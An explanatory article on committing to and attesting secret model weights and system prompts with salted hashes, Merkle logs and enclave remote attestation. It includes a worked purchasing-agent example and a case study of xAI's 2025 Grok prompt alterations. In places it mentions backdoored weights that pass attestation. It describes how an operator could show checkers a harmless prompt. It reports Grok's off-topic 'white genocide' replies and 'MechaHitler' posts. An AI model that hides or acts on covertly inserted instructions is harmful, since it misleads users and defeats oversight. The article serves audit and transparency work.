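# Attesting proprietary weights and confidential system prompts without disclosing them

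## Hashes, commitments and hardware attestation

A company can use cryptography and security features in computer chips to give outsiders some evidence about which AI system it is running, while keeping the system's inner workings secret. Suppose an AI agent buying on a customer's behalf is about to agree on a price with a vendor's sales agent. The vendor says that its agent runs a particular model, which an outside laboratory has tested, and that the agent's instructions forbid it from misstating delivery dates. The customer can't see the model or the instructions, and so far has only the vendor's word for these claims.

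The sales agent's behaviour depends largely on its weights and its system prompt. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and used to turn input text into output. Anyone who copies the weight file can run the model, so a company that paid for the training has good reason to guard it. The system prompt is text that the vendor puts before every conversation, and it may well include the lowest price the agent can accept.

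An organization may have reasons besides commercial secrecy to hide its model and prompts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. Applicants who knew the model and its scoring rubric could tailor their proposals to the model instead of the science, so the agency has grounds to hide both. But applicants also have a fair claim to know that the agency used the declared model and rubric on their own proposals.

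The operator is the party that runs the model or agent and wants to keep it secret. The counterparty is anyone who deals with the operator but cannot inspect the model or agent, such as a customer, a user, another agent or a regulator. The artifact is what the operator keeps secret, whether a weight file, a system prompt or the agent's code.

### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any practical size and returns a short, fixed-length string called a digest. Dang's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a US federal standard, specifies one such function, SHA-256, which returns 256 bits whether the input is a one-line prompt or a weight file of several hundred gigabytes. The glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists two properties that an approved function should have. It should be one-way,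 meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest, and collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. Collision resistance allows a digest to identify a file, so two parties who compute the same digest can assume they hold the same file.

The one-wayness of a hash doesn't stop anyone from hashing a guess and comparing the result, so a plain digest hides only an artifact that is hard to guess, as lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU point out. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a proposal for running a model on several parties' private data, states without this caveat that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, explicitly assumes that the artifact has enough entropy, or unpredictability, to defeat brute-force guessing.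 Privately trained weights easily meet that condition, but a short prompt made of stock phrases may not.

To prevent guessing, the operator can hash the artifact together with a salt, which is a long random value. The NIST glossary's most general definition of *salt* is a non-secret value that stops an attacker from reusing the results of one computation on another. Here, however, the operator must keep the salt as secret as the artifact, because anyone who knows it can go back to hashing guesses and comparing the results.

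With a salt, a hash becomes a commitment. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, compares a commitment to a locked, opaque box that one person hands to another before giving up the key. In symbols, the operator takes a message m (the artifact) and a random value r (the salt) and computes

c = Commit(m; r) = H(m, r),

where H is the hash function. The operator publishes c. To open the commitment later, it reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it equals c.

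A commitment scheme must be hiding and binding. Hiding means that c reveals nothing about m. Without it, the customer's agent could extract the vendor's price floor from the commitment before making a first offer. Binding means that nobody can feasibly find two different messages, each with its own salt, that give the same c. Without it, the vendor could negotiate under one prompt and, in a later dispute, open the commitment to a more innocent one.

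Rotem also bounds the strength of the hash construction in the random oracle model, which treats H as a truly random function. An adversary who sees c and tries to tell which of two candidate prompts it commits to learns nothing from the hash unless one of its own queries contains the salt. With a salt of λ bits and q hash queries, its chance of naming the right prompt is at most 1/2 + q/(2^λ − q). Breaking binding requires a collision, and for a digest of λ bits the chance of finding one is at most (q² + 1)/2^λ. For λ = 256 and q = 2^80, or roughly 10^24 hash computations, the adversary's advantage over random guessing is at most about 2^−176, and its chance of finding a collision is at most about 2^−96. No real hash function is random, and researchers have built contrived schemes that are secure in the model but insecure with every actual hash function. As of 2023, Rotem knew of no such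 break in a natural scheme.

No commitment scheme can guarantee both hiding and binding against an adversary with unlimited computing power. If c reveals nothing even to such an adversary, it must be consistent with many different messages, so an unlimited search could find a second opening. Designers therefore choose which property to make unconditional. The Pedersen commitment, common in the zero-knowledge proofs described below, makes hiding unconditional. It uses two public elements g and h of a mathematical group and sets c = g^r · h^m. Since r is uniformly random, c is uniformly random in the group for any m. Binding holds only if the committer does not know the exponent a for which h = g^a. A committer who knew a could open c to any other message m′ by presenting r′ = r + a(m − m′). *Commitment Schemes*, a chapter of an online cryptography text, therefore warns against letting the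 committer choose g and h. A counterparty offered a Pedersen commitment should find out where g and h came from.

An operator can use a Merkle tree to commit to many items, such as the pieces of a large weight file or every version of a prompt, with a single digest. The operator hashes each item to make a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one digest, the root, remains. Changing any item changes the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) uses such trees for public logs of website certificates. An inclusion proof shows that an item is under the root by supplying only the neighbouring digests on the path from its leaf to the root, about twenty for a million items. A consistency proof shows that a later root covers all the earlier entries, unchanged and in order, with any new ones after them. A public record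 with this append-only property is called a transparency log.

### Enclaves and remote attestation

A vendor can commit to one prompt and run another, so most designs use secure hardware to connect a digest with what is actually running. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is an environment that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the administrator. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, explains that data in main memory stay encrypted under keys that the hardware controls, and that the processor decrypts the data for use inside the enclave and encrypts them again before writing them back. Intel's SGX protects a single process this way, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run inside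 without being rewritten.

Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check what an enclave has loaded. It goes in four steps:

1. **Load.** The host machine copies the program image into memory and hands it over to the enclave.
2. **Measure.** The hardware hashes the image and keeps the digest, which in this setting has the name "measurement".
3. **Sign.** The hardware puts the measurement into a report, along with details of the processor and its firmware, and signs the report with a protected key. The chip maker has certified that key.
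4. **Compare.** The verifier follows the signature back to the chip maker's root certificate, then compares the measurement with a reference value, the digest it expects to see.

The verifier usually also sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that the signed report must include. Without it, the operator could replay an old report from a compliant configuration it no longer runs.

The measurement in step 2 covers only what the enclave holds at the start. ANSSI notes that software can later add memory pages that the report does not reflect. The usual solution is a chain in which each measured stage checks or measures the next before starting it. Weights can be included in the evidence in the same way. A measured server program hashes the weight file as it loads and places the digest in the attestation. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, this happens once, at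 startup, and every later inference refers to the same digest.

The reliability of an attestation report depends on who has access to the machine. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, and ANSSI judges the technology inadequate against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation signing keys by tapping the memory bus with equipment costing under a thousand dollars. Anyone who holds such a key can sign a false report. In the standard cloud case, the customer fears that the host will read its data. When a vendor vouches for its own confidential agent, the vendor may own the machine and would be the one to gain from a forgery.

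### Where the expected digest comes from

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a common vocabulary for the parties to an attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles below, and the last column applies them to the sales agent.

| Role | Task | In the example |
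|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The vendor's server and its enclave |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence against reference values and a policy | Checking software that the customer runs or trusts |
| Relying party | Decides, on the verifier's result, whether to go ahead | The customer's agent |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The chip maker |
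| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected digests | The vendor |

The vendor is both the party under examination and the source of the expected answer. In one use that Birkholz and colleagues describe, which also involves a secret machine-learning model, the model's owner does the checking instead. A manufacturer wants to run its model on devices that customers have bought, so its server releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes attestation. The manufacturer can decide for itself which device software to accept, but the customer dealing with the sales agent lacks the independent knowledge to make that kind of decision.

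For public software, the verifier can compute the reference value itself by downloading the source code, building the program and hashing the result, provided that the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields the same file bit for bit. If only the finished program is public, the verifier can hash that. If the artifact is secret, the verifier can do neither and has to take the reference value from the vendor. A match then establishes only that, in Imamura's words, "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". If the vendor's weights contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by some trigger, the vendor would supply the digest of the backdoored file and all four steps of the attestation would succeed. Imamura traces this point to Sadeghi and Stüble, who observed in 2004 that a program's digest identifies the program without guaranteeing anything about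 what it does.

An identifier still lets a counterparty detect a substitution, though it cannot show whether the new artifact is better or worse than the old one. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) addresses whether a test result still refers to the model people are using. Its approach relies on attestation reports, which change whenever the configuration changes, so an auditor can tie a signed response to one specific configuration without access to the weights. The labels that providers currently attach to their models' answers do not identify a configuration as reliably.

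To learn anything about the artifact's qualities, the counterparty needs a further statement from a source it has reason to believe. In property-based attestation, as *PAL\*M* (2026) describes it, the verifier gets the digests of artifacts that have a stated property from a trusted authority, and checks whether the attested measurement is among them. The counterparty then relies on the authority's judgement instead of the vendor's. Even a full match supports only a limited claim. Bicakci states explicitly that attestation can show which model and rubric scored a grant proposal, but not that the score was a good one.

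A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else. It relies on mathematics rather than an enclave. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that decides claims with a private model. The public statement is that the model reaches a certain accuracy on an auditor's test cases, and the private evidence, called the witness, is the model itself. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover with a valid witness always succeeds; it must have knowledge soundness, meaning that a prover who succeeds must possess such a witness; and it must be zero-knowledge, meaning that the exchange reveals only that a witness exists. By itself, the proof shows only that the insurer has a model with that accuracy,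 which may not be the one that decides next month's claims. The insurer therefore publishes a commitment to the model at the audit and, with each later decision, proves that the committed model produced it.

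## A worked case: committing to a negotiating agent's secret prompt

Suppose the customer in the opening example, now called the buyer, runs a purchasing agent whose system prompt sets the most the agent may pay. The buyer is now the operator, and the vendors bidding for its order are the counterparties. The buyer has promised the vendors that its agent will deal with all of them under the same instructions, and that nobody will lower the limit once the first offers are in. It can't prove this by showing them the prompt, because a vendor who knew the limit would bid just under it. So the buyer wants to publish a commitment to the prompt before bidding opens.

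The prompt is about 6,000 characters long. Nearly all of it is a template that the agent's software supplier publishes and the vendors have read. The buyer has filled in only the last line, which reads "Maximum total price in dollars: 68400". The vendors know that the limit is a whole number of dollars no higher than 100,000.

### Guessing the price from a plain hash

If the buyer publishes a plain SHA-256 digest of the prompt, a vendor can find the price by trial. It fills in the template with a price of $1, hashes the text and compares the result with the published digest, then repeats this for $2 and so on, making at most 100,000 guesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, the company Specops measured 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second on a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. At that rate, the whole search takes 3.6 microseconds.

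The benchmark measures password guessing, where the inputs are short. SHA-256 works through its input in blocks of 64 bytes, so a 6,000-character prompt needs about 94 blocks, and the search would take about a third of a millisecond. The vendor can avoid most of that work because the price is in the last line. It can process the shared beginning once, save the intermediate state and redo only the end for each price.

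A few more unknown fields would hardly slow the vendor down. If it also had to guess a delivery date within the next year and a preferred supplier out of fifty, there would be about 1.8 billion combinations, which would take less than a tenth of a second to try at the benchmark rate. Free text is harder to guess. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes monitoring data centres through hashes of their traffic, estimates how much text an attacker could recover from a hash. It assumes a specialised chip computing 200 trillion hashes a second, a worst-case rate borrowed from Bitcoin mining, and about 1,000 plausible choices for each next token (a word or piece of a word). In a month, one such chip could recover a meaningful passage of just under seven tokens. On these assumptions, a secret sentence of twenty words would be well out of reach.

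A plain digest also lets anyone check a leak. Suppose a former employee sends a vendor what he says is the buyer's prompt. The vendor can hash the text and compare the result with the buyer's digest, without having to trust the employee or get the buyer to comment. This works however long and unpredictable the prompt is, because the vendor already has the text and doesn't need to guess it.

Engineers found both weaknesses years ago in convergent encryption, which encrypts a file under a key that is the file's own hash. Two users who store the same file produce the same encrypted copy, so the storage service keeps only one. They had long known that someone who already has a file can use this to confirm that another user has stored it. *Drew Perttula and Attacks on Convergent Encryption* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2008) describes a further attack, which Perttula and Brian Warner found while looking at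 the storage system Tahoe-LAFS. If the file is a bank's form letter, an attacker who knows the standard text can try values for the account number and password until the result matches the stored copy. The Tahoe-LAFS wiki page *Convergence Secret* gives an example closer to the buyer's price, in which the attacker tries different numbers in a US tax form until a match reveals the victim's identity and salary.

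The discovery came just as Wilcox-O'Hearn was about to tell users that nobody could learn anything about their personal files this way. He suggests he missed the problem because a file's unpredictability depends on what the attacker already knows. A PDF of several million bytes is mostly predictable to someone who received the same letter with a few fields changed. A program therefore cannot tell from a file alone whether its plain hash is safe to publish. The buyer's prompt would look long and varied to such a program, even though the vendors already know everything in it except one number.

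Wilcox-O'Hearn also points out that the attack turns online guessing into offline guessing. A vendor that makes offers to find the limit has to go through the buyer's agent, which can refuse to answer or end the talks. Once the vendor has a digest, it can guess on its own computer, where the buyer can neither see nor limit the attempts. If a thousand companies use the supplier's template, an attacker can use a single table of 100,000 digests, about 3 megabytes, to find the limit of every company that publishes a plain hash.

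Some recent designs nevertheless rely on plain hashes. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) states that the hash of an agent's proprietary code leaks nothing about the code, so the owner can publish it. That is roughly true of a large program that no outsider has seen, although the hash would still confirm a leaked copy. It is false for a known program that contains a short secret setting. In Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, the agency publishes a signed manifest containing separate, unsalted hashes of its model, scoring rubric and prompt template. Suppose an applicant knew the rubric's wording from an earlier round but not the weights of its five criteria. If the weights are nonzero multiples of five per cent, there are 3,876 combinations to try. The record of each evaluation also contains a hash of the full model input, which joins the system prompt, the rubric and the applicant's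 own proposal. An applicant who obtained that record could test guesses against that hash too.

### Adding a salt

The buyer can stop the guessing by drawing a random 256-bit salt s and publishing c = H(s, prompt) instead. Even a vendor who guessed $68,400 correctly would need more than 10^59 years at the benchmark rate to try every possible salt. The buyer can also deny once more that a leaked prompt is genuine, provided the salt has not leaked with it, so the buyer should store the two separately. The buyer must not lose the salt, because the commitment can never be opened without it.

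Tahoe-LAFS adopted essentially this repair in version 1.0 by mixing an added secret into the hash that produces the encryption key. The repair works only if the added value stays secret, and not every design ensures that. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes signed records that tie a request sent to a hosted model to its answer. He warns that an observer can recover a predictable request from its hash by trying a dictionary of likely requests, and recommends that clients add a nonce. But the service echoes the nonce back, so an observer who sees it next to the hash can still test guesses.

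Even if the commitment itself reveals nothing about the prompt, people can sometimes recover or recognise the prompt from the model's answers.

### Where the salt ends and the prompt begins

A hash function takes a single string of bytes, so the buyer has to join the salt and the prompt before hashing them. If it simply writes one after the other, with no fixed boundary, it can later open the commitment in two ways. Suppose that it puts the prompt first and writes the salt as a string of digits beginning 0719. The hashed text then ends

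Maximum total price in dollars: 684000719…

The buyer can claim either that the prompt ended with 68400 and the salt began with 0719, or that the prompt ended with 6840 and the salt began with 00719. Both produce the same string and therefore the same hash, so a vendor who recomputes it will accept a limit of either $68,400 or $6,840. The commitment is therefore not binding, even though nobody has found a collision in SHA-256. Because the buyer chooses the salt, it can create this ambiguity on purpose.

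The simplest remedy is a rule that the salt comes first and is exactly 32 bytes long, with checking software that rejects any other length. The buyer can also write the length of each part in front of it, or use a format that marks the boundaries. In his formula for the Tahoe-LAFS repair, Wilcox-O'Hearn specifies that the comma between the secret and the file stands for "an unambiguous encoding of both operands". *Training Witnesses* (2026), which proposes a way to check how a developer trained a model, requires an encoding that is injective and domain-separated. Injective means that two different inputs never produce the same string of bytes. Domain-separated means that each string carries a label for its purpose, so that nobody can pass off a hash made for one purpose as a hash made for another. With both measures, the buyer's commitment becomes

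c = SHA-256(label ‖ s ‖ prompt),

where ‖ means joining end to end, the label is a fixed text such as "system prompt commitment, version 1", and s always takes up 32 bytes.

The buyer also has to preserve the prompt byte for byte. If a text editor changes the line endings, the opening will fail even though the wording is intact. Guan avoids this by putting every request into a standard form before hashing, so that differences in spacing or field order don't change the hash. The alternative is to hash one exact encoded version and hand over that version at the opening, which is enough for the buyer and leaves less to go wrong.

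### Putting the commitment into an attestation

So far the vendors know that the buyer has fixed some prompt, but not that its agent is using it. An enclave can make that connection if it runs a server program that the vendors can inspect:

1. **Publish.** The buyer publishes c before the bidding, in a place where it can't quietly replace it later, such as a public log.
2. **Start.** The enclave starts the public server program, which contains no secrets, and the hardware measures it.
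3. **Deliver.** The buyer sends the prompt and the salt to the running program over an encrypted channel.
4. **Recompute.** The program computes the commitment from the copy of the prompt in its own protected memory, and gives that same copy to the model.
5. **Report.** The program puts the commitment and the vendor's nonce into the attestation report. The prompt and the salt stay inside.
6. **Compare.** The vendor checks the hardware's signature and the measurement of the server program, then checks that the reported commitment equals c.

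Step 4 must use a single copy, because otherwise the buyer could have the program hash one prompt and run another. Step 5 uses a small field in the attestation report that the program inside the enclave can fill. Imamura puts a hash of a list of values in this field and sends the list alongside, so the verifier can recompute the hash and then read the values. Here the list would hold c and the nonce. The scheme depends on step 2, since the vendor needs the public code to confirm that the program passes the prompt to the model unchanged and adds no instructions of its own.

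An unsalted digest of the prompt anywhere in the same evidence would defeat the salt, because the vendor could ignore c and test its 100,000 guesses against that digest. The buyer might include one by accident. If it builds the prompt into the software image that the enclave loads at the start, the hardware's measurement is an unsalted hash of a mostly known file. Storing the prompt as a file on the enclave's virtual machine can also expose a digest. Imamura describes a Linux feature, the Integrity Measurement Architecture, that logs the path and hash of files as programs open them, so that a remote verifier can check each entry. If that log covered the prompt file, the vendor could test its guesses against the logged hash. Delivering the prompt over the encrypted channel and keeping it only in memory avoids both problems.

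*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, published in September 2026, comes close to this arrangement. A system prompt tells the model in the enclave what to work out from the parties' private data, for example which kinds of suspicious account appear on the lists of two banks. The enclave signs one statement about the model's weights and one about each private input. It then signs a third that ties these to the prompt and the output, by way of the hash

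h(π, σ_in, σ_M, y),

where π is the system prompt, σ_in and σ_M are the signed statements about the inputs and the model, and y is the output. A verifier who knows all four values can recompute the hash. For a private prompt, the design assumes that the owner has published a commitment, against which the verifier can check the attested hash.

The details in the paper's appendix do not quite support that check. The hash covers the prompt and the output together, so a vendor who holds a commitment to the prompt alone cannot compare the two. The hash also has no salt, so a vendor who had the other three values could try each of the 100,000 prices until one reproduced the hash. The nonce does not prevent this, because it is outside the hash and the vendor chose it. Replacing π with c solves both problems. The vendor then knows every value in h(c, σ_in, σ_M, y) and can recompute the hash without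 learning the prompt, while the public server program guarantees that c matches the prompt in use.

The paper does use salts for batches. To save on hardware signatures, the enclave can put all the parties' results into one Merkle tree and have the hardware sign only the root. Each party's inclusion proof then contains the leaf next to its own. If the buyer handled several vendors in one batch, a vendor would hold a digest of a competitor's session. The paper notes that these digests reveal nothing if the leaves are salted.

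The signing itself adds little to the running time. In the tests, which used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel server with one Nvidia H100 processor, hashing the inputs and outputs and obtaining a hardware signature added at most 0.18%. The overhead fell to 0.014% or less when the hardware attested once to a signing key held inside the enclave and the program used that key from then on.

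### Keeping the salt or changing it

The buyer now has to decide whether to show the same commitment in every negotiation. If it keeps the salt, c stays the same for as long as the prompt does, so a vendor who returns next month can see that the prompt hasn't changed. The buyer promised to keep the prompt unchanged for this tender, so a fixed salt works well here.

But the same feature shows vendors when the prompt does change. A vendor who sees a new commitment an hour after making an offer may well conclude that the buyer has adjusted its limit. Vendors who compare commitments can also tell that they are dealing with the same agent, even if the buyer uses a different name with each. The same problem arises when a person shows one digital credential to several websites. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Campbell, Yasuda and Fett, 2025), a standard for such credentials, suggests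 issuing a batch of copies, each with new salts, so that the websites can't match them.

The buyer should never reuse a salt for a new version of the prompt. Opening last quarter's commitment to settle a dispute reveals its salt, and if this quarter's commitment uses the same one, the vendors can again search for the limit with only 100,000 guesses. Even if the buyer never opens a commitment, returning to an earlier limit with the same salt would produce the same commitment as before, and the vendors would notice.

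With a fresh salt for each negotiation, the commitments look unrelated, so the buyer can no longer use them as evidence that it treated all vendors alike. It needs a proof of equality, which shows that two commitments contain the same prompt without revealing it, and an enclave can produce one. Imamura describes attestation as a hardware-backed form of zero-knowledge proof, in which a public program checks a statement about private data and the hardware attests to the result. Here, the program would take the prompt and both salts, recompute both commitments, and report only that they match the published ones.

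The Pedersen commitments from the previous section allow a purely mathematical proof. Let m be the digest of the prompt, treated as a number, and let the buyer use the random values r₁ and r₂ in two negotiations. Then

c₁ = g^r₁ · h^m and c₂ = g^r₂ · h^m, so c₁/c₂ = g^(r₁ − r₂).

The buyer publishes the difference d = r₁ − r₂, and anyone can check that c₁/c₂ equals g^d. The difference reveals nothing about m, because r₁ is still completely random to everyone else. If the buyer could pass this check with commitments to different numbers m₁ and m₂, they could calculate a = (d − r₁ + r₂)/(m₁ − m₂), the secret exponent linking g and h. A proper set-up ensures that nobody knows that exponent, so the buyer can't cheat this way. Hash commitments don't have this algebraic structure, so without an enclave the buyer would need a general zero-knowledge proof that covers the hash computation itself.

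### Opening a single clause

Suppose that a losing bidder complains that the agent passed its offer on to a rival. The buyer would like to show that the prompt contains the clause "Never tell one bidder what another has offered", but a single commitment to the whole prompt can be opened only by revealing everything, including the limit. It could avoid this by splitting the prompt into clauses and committing to each one separately:

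cᵢ = H(sᵢ, i, clauseᵢ),

where i is the position of the clause and sᵢ is its own salt. To open clause 12, the buyer reveals s₁₂ and the text of the clause, and the others stay hidden. The server program reports the full list of commitments, or a single Merkle root over them.

The IETF standard for digital credentials works in much the same way. The issuer replaces each item, such as a surname or a date of birth, with the hash of a short list containing a salt, the item's name and its value. The holder can then reveal one item without revealing the rest. Every item must have its own salt, and the standard suggests 128 random bits. If the buyer used one salt for all its clauses, opening clause 12 would reveal that salt, and the vendors could use it to guess the price in the last clause.

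The number of parts can reveal information. If the buyer adds a clause only when it wants to exclude a particular supplier, an extra commitment in the list would alert that supplier. For such cases, the IETF standard recommends decoys, which are hashes of random numbers that correspond to no item. It also has issuers shuffle the digests so that their order reveals nothing. Shuffling suits a credential better than a prompt because the order of instructions can affect how a model responds to them, so the formula above includes each part's position.

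Opening one clause proves that it was in the prompt, but the bidder can't rule out that a hidden clause cancels it, perhaps by making an exception for a favoured rival. The buyer can address this by opening every clause except the one with the price. This reveals little, because the rest of this prompt is public anyway.

### Prompts filled in at run time

Many agents don't use the same finished prompt twice. The software may insert the date, the vendor's name and the quantity at the start of each negotiation. A commitment to the finished text would then change every time, even with a fixed salt, and a vendor could not tell whether the instructions had changed or only the date.

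The buyer can solve this by committing separately to the template and to the inserted fields. Bicakci's grant system hashes its prompt template, rubric and submissions separately, so an auditor can see that the template stayed the same while the proposals changed. Guan allows a record to carry two commitments, one to the request the client sent and one to the request the service ran after filling in defaults or rewriting the prompt. A trusted intermediary that makes such changes can sign a receipt linking the original request to the changed one.

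In the buyer's case, the template is public, so it needs no salt and the vendors can hash it themselves. The date, quantity and vendor's name can appear openly in the report, and only the price needs a salted commitment. The server program builds the finished prompt from these pieces by a public rule, and reports the template's digest, the open fields and the commitment to the price.

Vendors can learn much more from this arrangement than from a commitment to the whole prompt. The public program can refuse any price field that is not a whole number between 1 and 100,000. A vendor who has checked the program then knows that the hidden part is a number and not an instruction, such as one to favor a rival. The program should also fix which fields are absent. One of Guan's options does this by including in the hash a list of the named fields that the request left empty, so that software along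 the way can't fill one in unnoticed. For the buyer's agent, the list could include a field for a preferred supplier, and the vendors would know that it was empty throughout the bidding.

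## Grok's altered system prompt in 2025, and what a log of commitments would have shown

The buyer in that example promised to keep one prompt fixed for one tender. But companies that run public chatbots edit their prompts often, and users usually can't tell when. In 2025, such edits caused several public controversies over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers people who tag it in posts on the social network X.

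On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The questions concerned baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted.

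xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, it said, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever did it had got around the company's review process. xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can see each edit to a public file. It also promised stricter review and a round-the-clock monitoring team.

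The circulated wording of the change came from Grok's own answers. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* quotes a version that orders the model to treat the genocide narrative as real "even if the query is unrelated", but cautions that Grok may have made this text up. Some people also suspected that the order reached the model through another tool, not the system prompt.

A similar episode had occurred in February. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could see it because xAI let Grok show its prompt to anyone who asked. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and said the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

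### What the published prompts were worth

The published files were useful for some months. In July 2025 Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, could quote the line that xAI had just added to stop Grok from adopting Musk's opinions as its own. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test by the newspaper's reporters, who ran Grok under past versions of the prompt and asked it 41 political questions under each. They found that by July 11 xAI's edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Commitments alone would not have allowed this test, because they don't reveal the text of the prompts.

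But the files did not always match what was running. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that xAI changed the public instructions over the July 4 weekend to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On July 8 Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a code update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. For 16 hours this update had added outdated instructions, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this text appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He urged xAI to stop publishing the prompts manually and instead use a process that updates the files whenever a new prompt goes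 live.

The AI Futures Project wants all AI companies to publish their prompts, and it relies on ordinary corporate law and whistleblowers to stop a company from publishing one prompt and running another. Those may well deter a deliberate lie, but by xAI's account the July mismatch was an accident, so no one inside the company would have known to report it.

xAI appears to have stopped keeping the files up to date. In September 2026 xAI's GitHub page gave November 18, 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompt files. The company had since launched Grok 4.6 and an agent called Grok Bot, both of which appear in the list of announcements on xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page. It did release the prompt of its coding agent, Grok Build, in July 2026, but as part of a single upload of the agent's code with no earlier versions, as Willison (2026) observed.

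Few other companies publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no published prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude chat apps, but not the descriptions of the tools the model can use.

Readers of a published system prompt can judge its instructions, but without attestation they can't know whether it is the one in use. An attested commitment lets a counterparty know that the same prompt is running today as yesterday, but not read it. A company can let people both read the prompt and verify that it is in use by attesting the published text, but if it wants to keep the prompt secret, it can offer only the commitment.

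### The May incident with a log

Suppose xAI had been running Grok in enclaves in May 2025, using a public server program that computes a salted commitment to the prompt, as in the previous section. Before using a new prompt, the program records the commitment and the product's name in a transparency log run by someone other than xAI, and the log adds the time. The program answers only with the prompt whose commitment is in the latest entry for that product, and it attaches a signed statement of the commitment to every reply. Each version of the prompt keeps its own salt, so if xAI restores an earlier version, the commitment is the same as before. The commitment covers the prompt template, but not the details that software fills in for each conversation.

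Call the commitment to the earlier prompt A and the commitment to the altered one B.

| Pacific time | What happened | What outsiders would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3:15 a.m., May 14 | Grok ran on its earlier prompt | Replies carrying A |
| 3:15 a.m., May 14 | Someone altered the prompt | A new log entry, B |
| Later that morning | Users noticed the off-topic replies | Those replies carrying B |
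| Later on May 14 | The off-topic replies stopped | A in the log again, with the time |
| Late on May 15 | xAI explained the incident | No new entry |

Anyone watching the log would have known at 3:15 a.m. that the prompt had changed. After xAI published its explanation, readers could have checked the time it gave and calculated exactly how long the altered prompt ran, which news reports give only as "a few hours". They could also have checked whether xAI restored the earlier prompt exactly, because that would have brought back commitment A, while a patched prompt would have produced a third commitment.

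On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. Four days later, xAI had still not clarified whether the altered prompt was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The signed replies could have settled this, since the altered prompt could not have directly produced a reply that carried A.

The log would not have shown what had changed, because an entry for a political order looks the same as an entry for a corrected comma. It also would not have identified the culprit, because the hardware attests to a program and the data it holds, not to the employee who supplied them. Outsiders would still have had only xAI's word that the change was unauthorized. They would have had to look at Grok's answers to find out whether the change mattered. Users did that within hours in May, without cryptography,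 because the effect was so crude.

A log would help more with a subtle change. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Outsiders could have checked that statement against a log. A new commitment would have contradicted it, while an unbroken run of A would have pointed to some other cause, such as further training. To detect further training, outsiders would also need a commitment to the weights.

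The log would have shown the July incident only if the server program treated the outdated lines as part of the prompt rather than the user's message. If the program committed to all the instructions that xAI's software put in front of the model, those lines would have produced a new commitment at about 11 p.m. on July 7. If it committed only to the prompt file, and other code could add the lines along with the user's post, the commitment would have stayed the same for all 16 hours. The program can guard against this by also signing a hash of whatever it treated as the user's message. Users know what they wrote, so their software can check that nothing was added.

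### Showing different users different prompts

An operator could try to evade detection by giving a harmless prompt to the people most likely to check. Suppose xAI served prompt A to journalists and researchers whose accounts it recognised, and prompt B to everyone else. Without a log, each group would receive genuine attestations, and the commitment it saw would never change. The groups would discover the difference only by comparing their commitments, which chatbot users rarely have a reason to do.

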